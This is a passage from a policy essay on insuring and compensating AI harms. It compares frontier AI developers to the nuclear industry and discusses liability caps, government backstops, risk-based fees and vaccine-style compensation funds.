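If a fund of $16 billion can't make P worth buying, somebody else has to insist on it. In the nuclear industry, some of that pressure comes from insurers and other reactor owners. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs engineers who inspect plants, and owners with worse results pay more. These ratings tend to agree with the regulator's reports, according to Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Reactor owners also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections. After one company ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

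Nuclear insurers have also estimated risk surprisingly well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. This is the best evidence that insurers can price a danger without a long record of disasters, although engineers can analyze a reactor's physical design part by part.

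An insurer's own losses would give it little reason to demand P. If it had sold D $2 billion of cover, P would save it an average of only $1 million a year. But D would pay for P, not the insurer. If the law required the insurance and only one insurer sold it, that insurer could refuse to cover D until D bought P. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) raises the worry about giving private companies this much power over public safety. Voters did not choose them, and they need not consider any losses except their own.

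Other developers have more at stake. A catastrophe at D could frighten customers away from every AI company and lead governments to shut some of them down. If it would cost the other developers' shareholders $1 trillion, P would be worth $500 million a year to them, far more than it costs. They have this reason to worry about D even without an industry fund, but a fund could give them the right to inspect its work, which they now lack.

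AI developers might not oversee one another well. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions, so one could help another without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and would be reluctant to show each other their training methods. They could also agree on weak standards that suited them all, or on expensive ones that kept smaller rivals out.

### Other pools and government backstops

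*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes starting smaller, by requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion in coverage and couldn't buy it from an insurer it owned by itself. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers, and would threaten to make existing insurers form a pool if the developers refused.

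That threat may be necessary. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of such cover for 6–10% of the limit per year, but that much more than $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those prices, an AI developer would pay $30 million to $50 million a year for $500 million of cover, while the owner of a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million for the same amount.

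*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two more sources of money. One is other developers, who would have to pay what a bankrupt developer can't. The other is catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, and the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

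Governments can cover losses that exceed private insurance. Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear treaty among mostly European countries, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the accident happened at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) proposes a similar role for government in AI, based on the Price-Anderson Act, with a pricing model and public oversight.

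CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI failures that hit many companies at once, and introduce it in stages. This could help people with routine injuries. In the earlier example, an insurer covering 10,000 heating companies needed $5 billion to cover a 1 in 100 chance that one bad update caused 1,000 explosions. If the government covered everything above $500 million, the insurer would need only a tenth as much. The government's share would cost an average of $45 million a year, and the government should charge the insurer at least that much to avoid subsidizing it.

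Terrorism insurance shows why governments offer such backstops and how they can go wrong. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines. Congress agreed to share future losses, and insurers returned to the market. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the program a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

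A government could avoid that by charging developers for the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts. Under the cap, D owes $16 billion of a catastrophe's cost, and the other $984 billion averages $984 million a year. If D paid that amount as a fee, P would halve the fee, saving D $492 million a year. With the $13 million from the cap and near misses, P would save D $505 million a year, the same amount it saves society, so D would buy P. The fee would work even for a disaster after which nobody could sue.

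The fee is difficult to set. Nuclear operators once paid the government a fee based only on their reactors' power output, which gave them no reason to run a plant more safely. Trout would base fees on a survey of experts, who would be paid more for answers that turned out to be more common than other experts had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty. He would include developers in the survey but could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He accepts that experts could collude and that the method needs more testing. A survey also can't reveal a danger that none of the experts has recognized.

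### How similar are reactors and AI models?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The two are similar enough for AI liability rules to borrow from the nuclear model, but they differ in several ways.

AI models change much faster than reactors, so an inspector's findings go out of date sooner. The AI industry also has far fewer companies to share the cost. Eight developers would each have to contribute $2 billion to a $16 billion fund, and the catastrophe that triggered the payments might also drive away their investors. Reactor owners still have income from selling electricity after an accident at another plant.

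Radiation is easier to trace than an AI model's influence, because instruments can detect it and scientists can estimate how much reached a town. Even so, the people with cancer near Three Mile Island lost their lawsuits because they couldn't prove their doses. Proving that an attack depended on a model's help would probably be harder still. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and an insurer might refuse to pay anybody until a court settled the question. A statute could require the insurer to pay for medical bills and funerals early, and let it recover the money later if the AI model had played no part.

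The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is that commercial reactors need a license to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, which is partly why owners take the industry's own inspectors seriously. No American agency licenses frontier models in this way, though CSIS notes that the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. If Congress copied the liability cap but not the licensing requirement, AI developers would get the nuclear industry's protection without its main obligation.

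Congress also had a stronger reason to offer a liability cap in 1957 than lawmakers have now. Electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, whereas AI developers have built frontier models without a cap. Developers might still want one to protect their investors, so lawmakers are in a good position to demand inspections, security rules and incident reports in return.

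### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say it lets the nuclear industry escape part of the cost of its worst accidents, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Estimates of this subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Two other economists reworked their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008, but warned that the figure was highly uncertain because little is known about the chance of very large accidents.

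The answer also depends on what would happen without the cap. D's cap leaves victims and taxpayers with an average of $984 million of uncompensated harm a year. Without the cap, D's bankruptcy would still leave them with $950 million, so the cap saves D only $34 million a year. Opponents exaggerate if they blame the cap for all $984 million, as do supporters who call it harmless because D could never have paid in full. If D grew until it could pay $500 billion, the same cap would save it $484 million a year, so a legislature should raise the cap as developers get richer.

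Supporters reply that, in exchange for the cap, victims can collect from a known source without proving carelessness or waiting for a bankruptcy court to divide up a ruined company. A law that shielded D from lawsuits without creating a fund would leave them with nothing. Three Mile Island supports the claim about speed, but only for living expenses and lost wages in a fairly low-cost accident. In a larger one, a federal court would have to approve a plan before the fund paid out more than 15% of its money. If the fund covered 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss, even a quick payment would give someone with a $1 million injury only about $16,000.

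### Could routine injuries use a fund?

The United States already has a fund for individual vaccine injuries. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of a combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and some makers left the market. Congress set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 to compensate injured people and keep vaccines available. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, funds the program.

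An injured person files a claim against the government, and a court official called a special master decides the case. A published table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot. If an injury fits the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants have to prove the cause, but nobody has to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The program has paid more than $5 billion, but it limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. People generally have to go through the program before they can sue a manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue over a vaccine's design at all.

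It would be hard to write a similar table for chatbots. A clinic records when a patient gets a vaccine, and doctors know roughly which reactions to expect. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a fifth of them had recently talked to a chatbot, a presumption based on timing alone would cover nearly 10,000 deaths, even if chatbots had contributed to very few. If the fund instead examined each person's conversations and medical history, it would have to do much of the work of a trial. Money alone would also not be enough for the plumber with the invented criminal record, who would need a correction, or for the rejected job applicants, who would need somebody to fix the software.

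A fund could also weaken lawsuits that already deter harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that compensation funds financed by a fixed tax give companies the least reason to be careful. If D paid the same fee per user however many people it injured, it would save nothing by taking precaution R, so it would stop spending the $400 million a year that R takes to halve its routine injuries. Charging each developer for the injuries it causes would solve this, but the fund would then have to decide which developer caused each injury.

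A narrower fund would make more sense for people who win in court but can't collect. It could pay the neighbor of the heating company with $480,000 in assets, or families with claims against a bankrupt chatbot company. States already have similar funds for customers of failed insurers, paid for by the surviving insurers. If courts awarded $10 billion a year for routine AI injuries and bankrupt companies left 2% of it unpaid, an annual industry levy of $200 million would cover the gap. D would still have to compensate the people it injured, so it would still buy R.
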